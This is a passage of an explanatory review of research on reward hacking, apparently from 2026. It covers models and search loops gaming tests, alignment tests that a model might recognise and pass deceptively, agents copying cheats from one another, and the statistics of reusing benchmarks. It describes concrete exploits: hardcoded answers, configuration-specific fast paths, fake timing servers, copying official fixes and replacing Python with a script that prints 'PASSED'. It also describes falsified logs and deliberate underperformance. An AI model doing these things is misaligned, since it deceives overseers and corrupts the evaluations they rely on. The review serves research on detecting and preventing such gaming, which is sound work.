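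More training after that point does not necessarily increase misalignment. In one version of the experiment, misalignment stayed flat once nearly every rollout hacked. Jose and Stastny point out that equal rewards had by then almost stopped GRPO's updates.

Rogero reports that ordinary safety training, using reinforcement learning from human feedback, stopped Anthropic's model from misbehaving in casual chats but not in more complex tasks. A safety test made up of chat questions would therefore have made the model look much safer than it was as an agent. Yudelson and Ivanov report that safety training on a more diverse set of tasks did work.

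Other teams have had trouble reproducing the spread. Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, got open models to hack consistently, but the wider effects varied between models and tests. In one test, a trading assistant could invent a compliance violation by a human colleague, which would lead the firm to expand its use of AI. One 7-billion-parameter Olmo model did this in 65 per cent of samples but misbehaved in at most 5.5 per cent on any other test. Yudelson and Ivanov ran Anthropic's six misalignment tests on their hacking models and found scores near zero, apart from a failure that Kimi K2.5 had shown before training.

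Nobody has established what causes the difference. Both models that Yudelson and Ivanov used do become broadly misaligned after supervised fine-tuning on bad examples, so neither is immune. Yudelson and Ivanov suspect that describing the exploits in documents beforehand teaches a model to treat hacking as a single trait with sinister associations. But Anthropic also saw misalignment when it described the exploits only in the prompt.

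### Telling the model that hacking is allowed

The most reliable remedy MacDiarmid and colleagues found was *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable. The model still hacked, but the behaviour no longer spread. A plausible explanation is that a permitted hack counts as following instructions, so rewarding it doesn't also reward defiance. Rogero cautions that researchers still understand the mechanism poorly.

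Jose and Stastny found the same benefit. Their prompt described passing the tests as the model's only goal and reward hacking as aligned behaviour in this case. The resulting models hacked but scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to hack.

Permission to hack didn't work as inoculation when it came from earlier training. Jose and Stastny trained a model on about 56,000 documents that presented hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then spoke well of hacking, even when challenged, and approved of its own hacks. But this attitude poorly predicted the effect of reinforcement learning. Once the model had learned to hack, its misalignment scores were higher than those of models that learned to hack without any inoculation (0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36).

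Inoculation prompting has had mixed results elsewhere. Golechha and colleagues saw no clear benefit, though they ran each prompt only once and used a KL penalty that may have affected misalignment. Yudelson and Ivanov tried the reverse, telling a model partway through training that hacking was completely unacceptable. Hacking dipped, then recovered, but no wider misalignment followed, which suggests that defying an instruction not to hack isn't enough to cause it.

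The technique can also hide hacking from a later test. In *Countdown-Code*, two Qwen models hacked in nearly every rollout when the training prompt included a sentence about making the test pass, and in almost none without it. A test that omits the sentence would show very little hacking, although the models can still hack when similar wording returns.

### Alignment tests have graders too

Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared the late o3 checkpoint with the model OpenAI released after further training, including safety training. They found that the effect of this later training depended heavily on the test. On a task about falsifying logs, misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent, and reasoning about oversight and scoring fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent. On an impossible coding task, such reasoning fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 per cent. On a test of deliberate underperformance, it rose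 from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent.

Even the large improvement on falsified logs is hard to interpret, because Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the released model had learned to be honest or had stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a simpler test, in which a hint offers a reward for giving an odd number against the user's instruction. The released o3 followed the hint less often than the late checkpoint did. Commenters on the post disagreed about how far safety training had removed the tendency and how far the model had learned to recognise such traps.

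An alignment test is itself a graded task, so a reward-seeker has reason to behave well on it. The late o3 checkpoint broke its promise only 9 per cent of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. If it recognised an honesty test, it could score about as well as a model that keeps promises for their own sake. Training it on the tests it fails might then just teach it what more graders reward. Golechha and colleagues saw a hint of this problem when they added different opening lines to the prompts of a reward-hacking Olmo model. Telling the model that it was under evaluation reduced misbehaviour more than telling it to act well, though the samples were small.

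Comparing a model's behaviour under different beliefs about the grader can reveal things that a good test score doesn't show, as long as the model doesn't recognise the comparison as a test. Højmark and colleagues searched about 80,000 rollouts for doubts about the planted information and found no clear case. In one rollout, a model wondered whether the information might be a red herring, but it still wrote code in the style it believed the grader preferred. The search would also miss any doubts a model didn't write down. Højmark and colleagues also tried the simpler method of stating the conflicting preferences in the prompt, but some models identified the conflict as a test and chose against the grader for that reason. With this method, the gap did not grow between the early and late o3 checkpoints, and in many comparisons it shrank.

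## Can repeated search game a test when the model is never retrained?

A search loop does not change the model's weights, so the model itself cannot learn to game the test, but exploits can still accumulate in the program or prompt that the loop revises. In the most detailed experiment so far, 30 per cent of the improvements that search loops found did not carry over to a configuration the loops had not measured.

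### Why keeping the best solution can favour an exploit

In the simplest search loop, the model sees the current best program and its latest test results, then writes a revision that replaces the program only if it scores higher.

Suppose the program has to handle inputs of any size, but the scoring script times it at only three. One revision makes the program 10 per cent faster at every size. A later revision makes it 30 per cent faster than the original at the three timed sizes and half as fast as the original at all the others. The loop replaces the first revision with the second because the score doesn't include the slowdown, and this can happen even if nobody asked for it and the model didn't intend it.

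If 1 revision in 20 contains an exploit that raises the score, the loop has a 54 per cent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁵) of accepting at least one exploit in 15 rounds. An accepted exploit tends to stay, because a revision without it is accepted only if it makes up the lost speed in another way.

In principle, every accepted change can raise the test score and still do harm. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) constructs a series of programs and scores each by how many inputs it answers correctly within a time limit. Each update raises this score, which climbs from 0 to k over the series, while the number of inputs answered correctly without a time limit falls from 2k to k. The proof shows that such a series exists, but not how often a real self-improvement loop would follow one.

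### Twenty-two tasks for graphics processors

In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Víctor Gallego measured how often real loops go wrong on 22 programming tasks for Apple graphics processors, ten from scientific computing and twelve from cryptography. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each drove a separate loop on nearly every task, for 10 to 15 rounds.

The loop ran each program in three configurations, which differed in features such as input size. The score measured how close the program came to the hardware's top speed, and any wrong answer set the score to zero. The held-out test ran only the final program, in a fourth configuration.

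Of 65 completed searches, 53 produced a program at least 5 per cent faster than the original in the tested configurations. In the held-out configuration, 16 of those 53 programs either gave wrong answers or were less than 5 per cent faster. The table gives one example of each kind of failure and a kind of gaming that the held-out test did not catch. Speeds are multiples of the original program's speed.

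| What happened | Programs | Example | Tested speed | Held-out speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast code for tested settings, slow code for others | 9 | Sumcheck (Opus 4.7) | 8.14 | 0.90 |
| Wrong answers in untested code | 2 | Table lookup (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 36.5 | Failed |
| Method suited only to the test data | 3 | Bucket sorting (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 6.87 | 1.02 |
| Harmless: no room for a speed-up | 2 | Number transform (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 1.40 | 1.01 |
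| Special code for a disclosed held-out setting | 4 (all passed) | Keccak hashing (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 10.4 | 15.7 |

Sumcheck is a step in a cryptographic proof, and the work it involves depends on a number d. All the tested configurations had d = 2. In round 4, Opus 4.7 added a fast path for that value, which it described as "the benchmark case". The held-out configuration had d = 3 and took the general path, which the loop had never timed. The instructions banned building configuration values into the program as constants. The fast path did not break this rule, because the program read d while running and then checked whether it was 2.

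In the lookup task, the tests never ran the arithmetic for one of the two number systems. Gemini's code for that arithmetic contained a constant that was off by 5 parts in about 8.6 billion, which made the answers wrong. The bucket-sorting program was tested on data that spread evenly across the buckets, but the held-out data sent about 38 per cent of the traffic to a single bucket, and the program's collision handling became a bottleneck. The harmless number transform had reached the limit of the computer's memory speed, so no program could have run much faster.

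The Keccak program passed the test by gaming it. The task description had accidentally included the held-out configuration, and Gemini wrote a branch for exactly those values. Gallego counts this among the improvements that carried over, so it is not part of the 30 per cent figure.

Some cases are harder to classify. On a multiplication task, Opus 4.7 more than doubled the tested speed by rewriting a shared routine. The held-out configuration used the routine five times as often, which exhausted the processor's fast storage and cut the speed to 0.34 of the original. The program contained no check for particular settings, and in ten rounds the model's reasoning never mentioned the held-out configuration. Gallego used one language model to classify the cases and a second to classify them again without seeing the first one's grades. The two agreed on the exact type in 15 of 21 cases, and on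 whether the program was gamed or harmless in 18.

### How much did the loops game the tests?

Eighteen of the 53 improvements (34 per cent) were tailored to particular settings or data, counting the four programs that exploited a disclosure but not the two harmless cases. Another 33 (62 per cent) carried over without such tailoring, and many of these were substantial. On the lookup task where Gemini's program failed, other programs ran 4.8 to 27 times as fast as the original in the untested number system.

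Most of the failures also did little damage. Twelve of the 16 programs ran at 0.88 to 1.02 times the original speed in the held-out configuration, so they lost their gain but were not much slower than the original. Two gave wrong answers, and the other two ran at 0.34 and 0.23 times the original speed.

For three of the searches, Gallego later measured the held-out speed of each successive best program. At first, the tested score and the held-out speed rose and fell together. Once code tailored to the tested configurations entered the program, the tested score kept rising, but either the held-out speed fell below the original program's or the answers became wrong. A held-out test before that round would not have revealed the problem. These three searches were chosen as examples, so they don't show how often the scores diverge.

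Removing the held-out details from the task descriptions stopped the models from exploiting them. Gallego reran the three affected tasks with all three models, using both the original and the edited descriptions. Four programs written from the original descriptions had special code for the disclosed settings, and none of their counterparts did. One program written from the edited descriptions did cover a held-out setting, a standard digest size that GPT-5.5 presumably knew from its training, but GPT-5.5 tuned the code equally well for the other sizes.

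The effect on held-out performance is much less clear. Seven of nine programs passed with the details disclosed, and eight of nine without them. On one task, GPT-5.5's held-out speed dropped from 2.31 to 0.68 when the details were removed, which Gallego takes as evidence that the leak had hidden a failure. But on the same task, Gemini's held-out speed rose from 0.54 to 2.17, and Opus went from giving wrong answers to a speed of 2.29. With only one search per model and condition, these changes could easily be due to chance.

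Repeating three searches with Opus 4.7 confirmed that individual outcomes vary. The sumcheck program again ran at about 0.89 of the original speed in the held-out configuration, but different code caused the slowdown. Another search again produced a successful program, and the multiplication task produced no improvement. If the 53 improvements were independent, the 95 per cent interval for the failure rate would run from about 20 to 44 per cent. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the same tasks and models recur and all the programs ran on one type of chip.

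### Gains that were only noise

A loop's score can also exceed its held-out result when nothing has gamed the test. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as solving maths problems. In each round, the loop chose the best of four versions and kept it if it beat the current one. The final score exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out items by 13 to 20 percentage points when the loop used 16 test items, and by 1 to 5 points when it used 256.

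The cause is the regressional Goodhart effect, since the highest of several noisy scores tends to be a lucky one. Suppose a new instruction lowers accuracy by 2 points, and the error in measuring the change is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points. The new instruction will seem better than the old one 16 per cent of the time, and in those cases it will appear to raise accuracy by about 1 point on average. Bad proposals were common in these loops, where only 4 to 39 per cent of new versions after the first rewrite improved on the one they were meant to replace.

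Noise explains little of the results on the graphics processors. Gallego timed four of the original programs repeatedly, and the scores for three of them varied by less than 1 per cent. The score for the fourth, the number transform, varied by about 10 per cent, so a small gain there could be luck.

### Other search loops

Three larger or more open-ended studies let agents run their own experiments. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) had agents write a program that identifies the Quran verses in a speech transcript. *InferenceBench* (2026) gave agents two hours to make a language model answer requests as fast as possible. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents improved parts of Amazon's book recommendations over twelve weeks.

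| Study | What the agents optimised | What went wrong | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Askarbekuly and colleagues | Errors on 258 recordings | Memorised answers | 3 of 3 Codex runs, 0 of 3 Claude Code runs |
| *InferenceBench* | Server speed | Forbidden shortcuts | 11 of 180 runs |
| Chandran and colleagues | Similarity of books in a group | Groups too small to use | 1 of 2 systems, no rate per run |

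The rates are not comparable because the studies looked for different things and gave their agents different opportunities. In the Quran study, agents were scored on the same recordings they were working on, and each failure report included the expected verses. Codex's programs ended up containing 19 to 41 verse numbers, some of which may be legitimate constants. One program matched a single garbled transcript directly to its answer.

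The memorising came late in the search. Claude Code stopped after 12 or 13 experiments with an error score of 0.06 to 0.09, where lower is better. At that stage Codex was only moderately ahead, at 0.03 to 0.04. Codex ran up to 30 experiments and finished between 0.005 and 0.010, largely by adding special cases for the remaining failures.

Askarbekuly and colleagues then held back 107 recordings, removed the expected answers from the failure reports, told the agents about the held-out test and isolated the runs from one another. No program in the new runs contained a hardcoded verse number. They made all four changes at once, so we cannot separate the effects, although removing the answers must have made memorising much harder.

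Codex had also developed a good general method despite its memorising. In the new runs, its average held-out error in finding and separating verses was 0.085, compared with 0.121 for Claude Code. One Codex program did worse overall because it mistook one of the test's only two recordings of ordinary speech for a recitation. The best program replaced a hand-built one in a real product. Its total error was 0.079, compared with 0.760 for the hand-built program, but 0.5 of the hand-built program's error came from one of those two recordings.

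*InferenceBench* prohibited shortcuts, and a separate agent inspected each run for them. The agents under test could also cheat through the server that produced the timings, which they controlled. One agent subverted the measurement so that its server reported generating 118 million tokens, or pieces of text, per second. The server also passed the accuracy check, with 122 correct answers against a threshold of 121.6. A human audit of 50 runs found one violation that the inspecting agent had missed and no false alarms.

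When agents had eight hours instead of two, the average speed-up fell from 3.37 to 3.24 for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 2.96 to 2.81 for Sonnet 4.5. *InferenceBench* attributes part of the decline to more failed runs, including some flagged for reward hacking, but does not give separate counts. More time did not necessarily mean more optimisation, either. In the main two-hour experiment, the median run tried only one set of non-default options for the most popular server software. An ordinary automated search, which can only change documented settings and so cannot write a fake server, reached an average speed-up of 11.53, compared with 8.08 for the best agent.

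At Amazon, one system grouped similar books into a hierarchy. Its agent found that it could raise the similarity score by adding groups, until many of the deepest groups held a single book. The team restricted the number of levels and added a measure of usability. In 15 runs with more than 150 experiments, the agent never met all three of the team's criteria at once. Chandran and colleagues conclude that the criteria conflict, so this result doesn't mean the agent gamed the score in every run.

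Chandran and colleagues also argue that their agents could not game the metric because the agents could not edit the evaluator. The oversized hierarchy shows that this protection isn't enough, since the agent raised the score by changing only the model. They say the problem was impossible in the other system because it had a single score. But a single score can also be gamed, and gaming would be harder to notice with no other measure for comparison. The gains in that system look real. The share of held-out purchases that appeared among six recommendations rose from 3.79 per cent to an average of 6.18 per cent over 11 dates.

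A search loop may also change what it looks for if it receives a second measurement. *A-Evolve-Training* (2026) describes an automated search for ways to train a 30-billion-parameter model. The internal score reached record highs while the result on an external test stayed between 0.84 and 0.85. The system then began looking for changes that would improve the external result even if they lowered the internal score. That probably made the search more useful, but it also made the external test a target of optimisation.

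### When a model judges its own revisions

In self-refinement, a model writes something, a second copy scores it and comments on it, and the first copy revises. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration of gaming in this setup, using 23 college application essays. GPT-3.5 was both author and judge for five rounds. The judge's score rose and then levelled off, while ratings from human graders using the same rubric fell in the last round. Only grammar and punctuation kept improving according to both the judge and the human graders.

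This loop kept every revision, whatever its score, so selection cannot explain the result. The pressure came from the judge's comments, which the author tried to satisfy. Another copy of GPT-3.5 that saw one essay at a time gave scores close to the human ratings. The gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings was clear when author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, but not statistically significant when they saw different numbers. Pan and colleagues suspect that shared history leads the two copies to misread the rubric in the same way. The effect was weaker in GPT-4, whose later essays also improved in the human ratings.

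More recent results are mixed. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that a single automatic rewrite of 60 machine-learning papers raised their average scores from AI reviewers, and attributes the rise to gaming. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), scores also rose after revision, but a manual check of 22 papers found changes consistent with the higher scores. The check looked at whether the revisions addressed the reviewers' complaints, which is not quite the same as whether the papers improved.

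Repeated revision doesn't always raise a model judge's score. In *LLM Review* (2026), where models gave one another feedback on creative writing, the judge's scores for two qualities fell after the fourth round. The average difference between the judge's scores and human ratings was at most 0.018 on a five-point scale. The work itself may also stop improving early. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) found that almost all the benefit of self-revision on a question-answering test came from the first pass.

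### When agents can see one another's work

The loops above pass an exploit from one version of a solution to the next. Agents that share a record of their work can also pass exploits to one another. This happened by accident in an early run of the Quran study, when a Codex agent read another agent's unfinished solution through a shared version history. Askarbekuly and colleagues discarded that run.

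Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied such sharing in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each model session in each round as one agent. About 80 per cent of the agents used a single model, gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass every test. The instructions prohibited writing special code for the test inputs and told agents to report a task they could not complete.

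Among agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams of 4 and 16, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, while the shared record was still empty. The cause was probably a sentence in the team instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and did not see the sentence. Stating the selection rule increased gaming before any selection had taken place.

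In later rounds, 94 per cent of agents who saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. This comparison could be misleading if some problems were easier to cheat on, but planting a single accepted cheat in the record also raised the cheating rate, from 44 to 96 per cent for gpt-5.6-luna, from 9 to 86 per cent for gpt-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for gpt-5.6-terra.

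A search loop can use an exploit only after the model proposes it, whereas a shared record lets the whole team see one agent's discovery in the next round. If each agent independently had a 7 per cent chance of cheating, a team of 16 would have a 69 per cent chance of producing at least one cheat in its first round.

Agents can still copy a rejected cheat if they can read it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. Copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent when the record said that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat acts as permission. It also supplies a working method, which would explain why agents copied rejected cheats too.

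Warnings from honest agents worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. When the team chat contained a warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the record showed the cheat without a label, and 82 per cent did if the record marked it as accepted.

Exposure had a weaker effect on later tasks. Within the same conversation, 70 per cent of agents who had seen an accepted cheat also cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32 per cent of those who had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 per cent respectively. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw unlabelled work from six neighbours, cheating on the first problem rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds if honest agents stayed silent. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

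The model also made a large difference. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time.

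## How fast does a fixed test lose its value when it is reused?

Hu and Tang found that lucky scores on a fixed test can mislead developers even if no agent games it. The damage grows as developers or search loops take more information from the test. In theory, a hundred rounds of feedback can ruin a test with a few hundred tasks. In practice, image benchmarks and data-science competitions have held up much better, but agents that can reach the answers or the grader may spoil a test on its first use.

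### The best of 100 equal agents

Suppose developers run 100 agents on the same 200 tasks, and every agent has a true success rate of 50 per cent. The standard error of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5/200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The highest of 100 independent, normally distributed scores is on average 2.5 standard errors above the mean. The top score should therefore be about 59 per cent, which is 9 points above the agent's true success rate.

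The winner's luck doesn't carry over to a second set of 200 tasks, so it scores 50 per cent there on average. This corrects the inflated score only if the developers choose the winner before they look at the new results. If they run all 100 agents on the second set and take the best score again, that score will also be about 9 points too high.

The error grows slowly with the number of agents, from 5 points for the best of 10 to 11 or 12 points for the best of 1,000. It shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so the best score among 100 agents would be less than 3 points too high on a test with 2,000 tasks.

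*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes. Some companies privately tested several variants of a model there and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. If all 27 had been equally good, the highest score would on average have been about two standard errors too high. Real variants differ in quality, so some of the winner's lead is usually genuine.

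### Learning the answers from the scores

The error can grow much faster when each result shapes the next attempt. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) describe a simple attack on a competition leaderboard. Suppose a participant submits 100 lists of random answers to a test of 200 yes-or-no questions, keeps the lists that scored above half, and takes a majority vote among them on each question. Each of these lists is right slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines their small advantages. The vote should score about 65 per cent, compared with 59 for the best single list. With 400 lists, the vote reaches about 78 per cent, while the best single list stays near 60. On new questions, the vote would still be right half the time.

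The error from this attack grows with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test items. If the submissions are fixed in advance, the error grows only with √(ln(k)/n).

An analyst can get a similar result by accident. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 attributes and a random label. Their simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. It scored over 63 per cent on the held-out examples, although no classifier can beat 50 per cent on random labels. The score was inflated because the analyst had already used the held-out examples to choose the attributes.

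### Two ways to reveal less

Dwork and colleagues' remedy, the *reusable holdout*, lets the analyst study the training data freely but use the held-out data only through a program called Thresholdout. When the analyst checks a result, Thresholdout compares its value on the two sets. If the values differ by less than a threshold of a few points, the program returns the training value, so the analyst learns only that the two roughly agree. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out value with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. Once the budget runs out, the program stops returning values.

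With enough held-out data, each answer is very likely to be close to the true value. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues explain in *The reusable holdout* that the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number of failed checks grows more slowly than quadratically. *The Generic Holdout* notes that ordinary adaptive reuse supports only a linear number of questions.

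The proof only applies to very large tests, however. According to the theorem's formula, answering 100 questions to within 10 points with 95 per cent confidence takes about 14 million held-out examples, even if fewer than 10 of the questions reveal overfitting. Thresholdout still prevented the overfitting in the random-label experiment, which used much looser settings than the proof requires.

Blum and Hardt's Ladder method, designed for leaderboards, publishes a new score only when a submission beats the participant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise, it repeats the old score. With a margin of 5 points, a participant sees at most about 20 improvements, however many submissions they make. Their formula implies that about 40,000 test items keep the published best score within 10 points of the truth after 100 submissions. A million submissions would require only about twice as many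 items.

They also tested a version that sets the margin automatically on 1,785 submissions to a competition on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests, and the ranking hardly differed from Kaggle's own. The guarantee weakens if one participant uses several accounts, because the number of test items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts, according to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015).

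Both methods keep a score close to what the same solution would earn on new items from the same source with the same grader, but they don't improve the grader. If commenting out assertions passes the tests on most tasks, an agent that comments them out will earn a high score under either method, and that score will correctly predict that the agent will pass most new tasks.

### Counting the bits of feedback

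In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego derives a limit on overstatement from the amount of feedback alone. Let N be the number of test instances, B the range of possible scores on one instance, and k the number of bits of feedback the search receives. With probability at least 1 − β, the score of the final solution exceeds its true average by at most

B√(((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2N))

The proof works by counting the solutions the search could propose. There are at most 2ᵏ possible sequences of k bits, and each determines what the search proposes next. Including the starting solution, there are therefore at most 2ᵏ⁺¹ possible solutions, and none of them depends on which instances the evaluator draws. For any one of them, the chance of a large overstatement falls exponentially as N grows. The formula gives the error size at which these chances, summed over all possible solutions, total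 at most β. This holds for any search strategy, including one designed to game the test.

Gallego applies the formula to a search with ten rounds, three test instances and β = 0.05. Suppose each round returns a single bit, indicating whether the new solution beat the old one. The limit on overstatement is then 1.33B, which is uninformative because no score can be overstated by more than B. Lowering the limit to 0.1B requires about 530 test instances.

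The actual loops returned a separate speed for each configuration. If each speed is counted as a 64-bit number, ten rounds return 1,920 bits, which would require about 67,000 instances. A single overall score rounded to a whole percentage point carries at most 6.7 bits, so ten rounds would require only about 2,500 instances. These are worst-case figures, because the formula treats every digit as useful to the search, including those that are mostly timing noise. The formula also assumes that the instances are random draws from the population that matters, which a few hand-picked configurations are not.

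### When a solution can recognise the test

A better proof could not lower this limit by much in general, because Gallego also constructs a search whose overstatement grows at the same rate, √(k/N). Suppose there are 12 equally common kinds of instance, and a program can tell which kind it is running on. A test with 48 instances will probably contain more of some kinds than others. The search groups the kinds into six pairs and uses one comparison per pair to learn which kind is more common in the test. The final program does well on the more common kind in each pair and equally badly on the other.

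The program's true average doesn't change, because all the kinds are equally common outside the test, but its test score rises. If the program can shift its score on an instance by as much as half of B in either direction, six comparisons raise the test score by at least 3 per cent of B on average. The rise was about 14 per cent in Gallego's simulations.

The attack works only if solutions can recognise test instances. Programs that read their settings while running can do this, and so can a competitor who submits a separate answer to each question.

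Writing special branches to raise a test score becomes much harder when nobody can list the possible settings in advance. One of Gallego's examples is the number-theoretic transform, a step in some encryption schemes. It uses a modulus, and published standards contain only a handful of these, so a programmer can write a branch for each. The problem size, however, might be any of about 100,000 values, so a program with branches for 128 of them would hardly ever encounter one. Gallego proves that on a test with 2,048 instances, these branches can raise the score by at most 1.8 per cent of the largest shift possible on one instance. In simulation, the same number of branches gained about 14 per cent when they covered every possible setting.

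A program can get around this protection by branching on ranges of sizes instead of single values. In another simulation, with 25,600 equally likely values, branching on ranges overstated the score by more than 40 times as much as branching on single values. A setting with too many values to list also doesn't protect against a method that merely suits the test data, such as the bucket-sorting program described earlier.

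### Why did the old benchmarks survive?

Two large studies from 2019 found far less damage from reuse than the theory allows. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, image benchmarks that researchers had reused for almost ten years. Accuracy on the new test sets was 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet.

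Later models tended to lose less accuracy on the new images than earlier ones, even though researchers had developed them after more rounds of testing on the old images. If overfitting to the old images had caused the drop, later models should have lost more. Each extra point on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test, and the ranking of the models barely changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. They could almost reproduce the original ImageNet scores by using only the easiest images they had collected. However, overfitting that affected every model equally would not show up in this comparison.

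Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues avoided the problem of harder images in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* by studying 120 Kaggle competitions. Kaggle usually splits a test set at random into a public part, whose scores participants see during the competition, and a private part that decides the winner. The two scores matched closely in most competitions. Even among the top submissions, any overfitting typically added less than 1 percentage point to public accuracy. The exceptions usually had a non-random split or a very small test set, such as one with 209 public items.

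These results are surprising given how heavily people used some of the tests. One vote-prediction competition received 35,247 submissions for a public test with 696 items. With that many submissions, the worst-case formula for adaptive reuse sets no limit on the error.

The size of the tests is part of the explanation. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) calculated that ImageNet's 50,000 validation images could measure about 257,000 models to within 1 point of their true scores, provided that researchers fixed the models in advance.

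A reused test also keeps more of its value when the models are similar. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models and found that two models were both right or both wrong on 85 per cent of images on average. If the models' mistakes had been independent, the figure would have been 62 per cent. Similar models get lucky on the same images, so luck adds less to the best model's score. The figures imply a correlation of about 0.6 between the models' errors. With that correlation, the best of the 100 equal agents would score about 5.6 points too high instead of 9.

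People also use scores less aggressively than in the attacks. Blum and Hardt point out that an analyst who only checks whether a new model clearly beats the previous best is in effect following the Ladder. Competitors who want a useful model also have little reason to submit random answers.

These three 2019 studies are not entirely independent, because Benjamin Recht and Ludwig Schmidt worked on all of them. But Mania and colleagues cite a separate team, Yadav and Bottou, who found no overfitting on a new test set for MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits.

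### Agents that can reach the answers

This record is weak evidence of how well tests keep their value when agents take them. Kaggle participants submitted predictions and received scores, but normally couldn't read the hidden labels or alter the scoring program. A coding agent may work on the same machine as its grader or have internet access to the official solution, and reading one answer file can reveal more than thousands of scores would.

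The methods of the 2019 studies would also miss many exploits. An exploit that works on every task raises public and private scores alike, and if all the agents use it, their ranking may not change. Similarity between models protected ImageNet, but it could make this problem worse, since similar agents are more likely to find the same exploit.

Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, examined 2,385 agent runs on 15 benchmarks. A language model judged whether a shortcut was available, whether the agent used it, and whether doing so earned undeserved credit. The team found evidence of reward hacking in 67.0 per cent of runs on the Frontier Science benchmark and on 66.7 per cent of tasks in the AutoLab benchmark. Where they could compare scores with and without the shortcut, it raised the score by between 0.45 and 1.00.

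The rates for these two benchmarks don't describe all 15. None of the cases required developers to reuse a test, and some are as hard to classify as a copied patch. On one AutoLab task, for instance, an agent got full marks by submitting a published optimal sorting network, which it may have known from its training.

### What went wrong with the coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of real software bugs, lost its value for more than one reason. Epoch AI (September 2026), in "SWE-bench Verified", reports that OpenAI gave up on it in February 2026 because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. The first problem, called *contamination*, raises scores, while faulty tests of this kind lower the scores of agents that do the work correctly. Both problems differ from the selection among private variants that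 distorted Chatbot Arena, and both can occur without the agent gaming anything during the test.

A test can be especially misleading when it requires details missing from the instructions and the agent remembers the original fix. For example, if the test demands a function name that the instructions never mention, that agent will pass more easily than one that works out its own fix.

Researchers can separate faulty tests from gaming on SWE-Bench Pro, the intended successor. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 731 public tasks, repaired 391 and discarded 89. In 403 of these 480 tasks, the main fault, such as an unstated requirement or a defect in the grading set-up, could make a correct solution fail. Another 56 gave away part of the solution or had tests that were too weak.

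Gaming, by contrast, raised scores. One model copied the official solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. This copying affected 48 per cent of the benchmark but inflated the score by only about 16 points, because the model still solved 237 of those tasks when GitHub was blocked.

New tasks would not fix gaming of this kind if agents kept the same access. The original grader ran on the machine the agent had just used, so an agent could score 1 by replacing Python with a script that printed "PASSED". Dan and colleagues now cut off the internet and grade each patch in a fresh copy of the environment. This stops such exploits from raising scores, though agents may still try them. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) found that nearly every model tested searched for official fixes to hard problems, even in an environment where it could not find them.

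The repaired benchmark is close to its ceiling. Claude Opus 5 solves all but 4 of the 642 remaining tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 all but 6, so the full set can hardly rank the best systems. Scores on a harder subset range from 53 to 98 per cent. But that subset has only 51 tasks, so the standard error is about 7 points for a system that solves half of them. If developers pick the best of many versions on such a small test, much of that version's lead over the others will again be due to luck.

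## What does a single evaluation fail to see?

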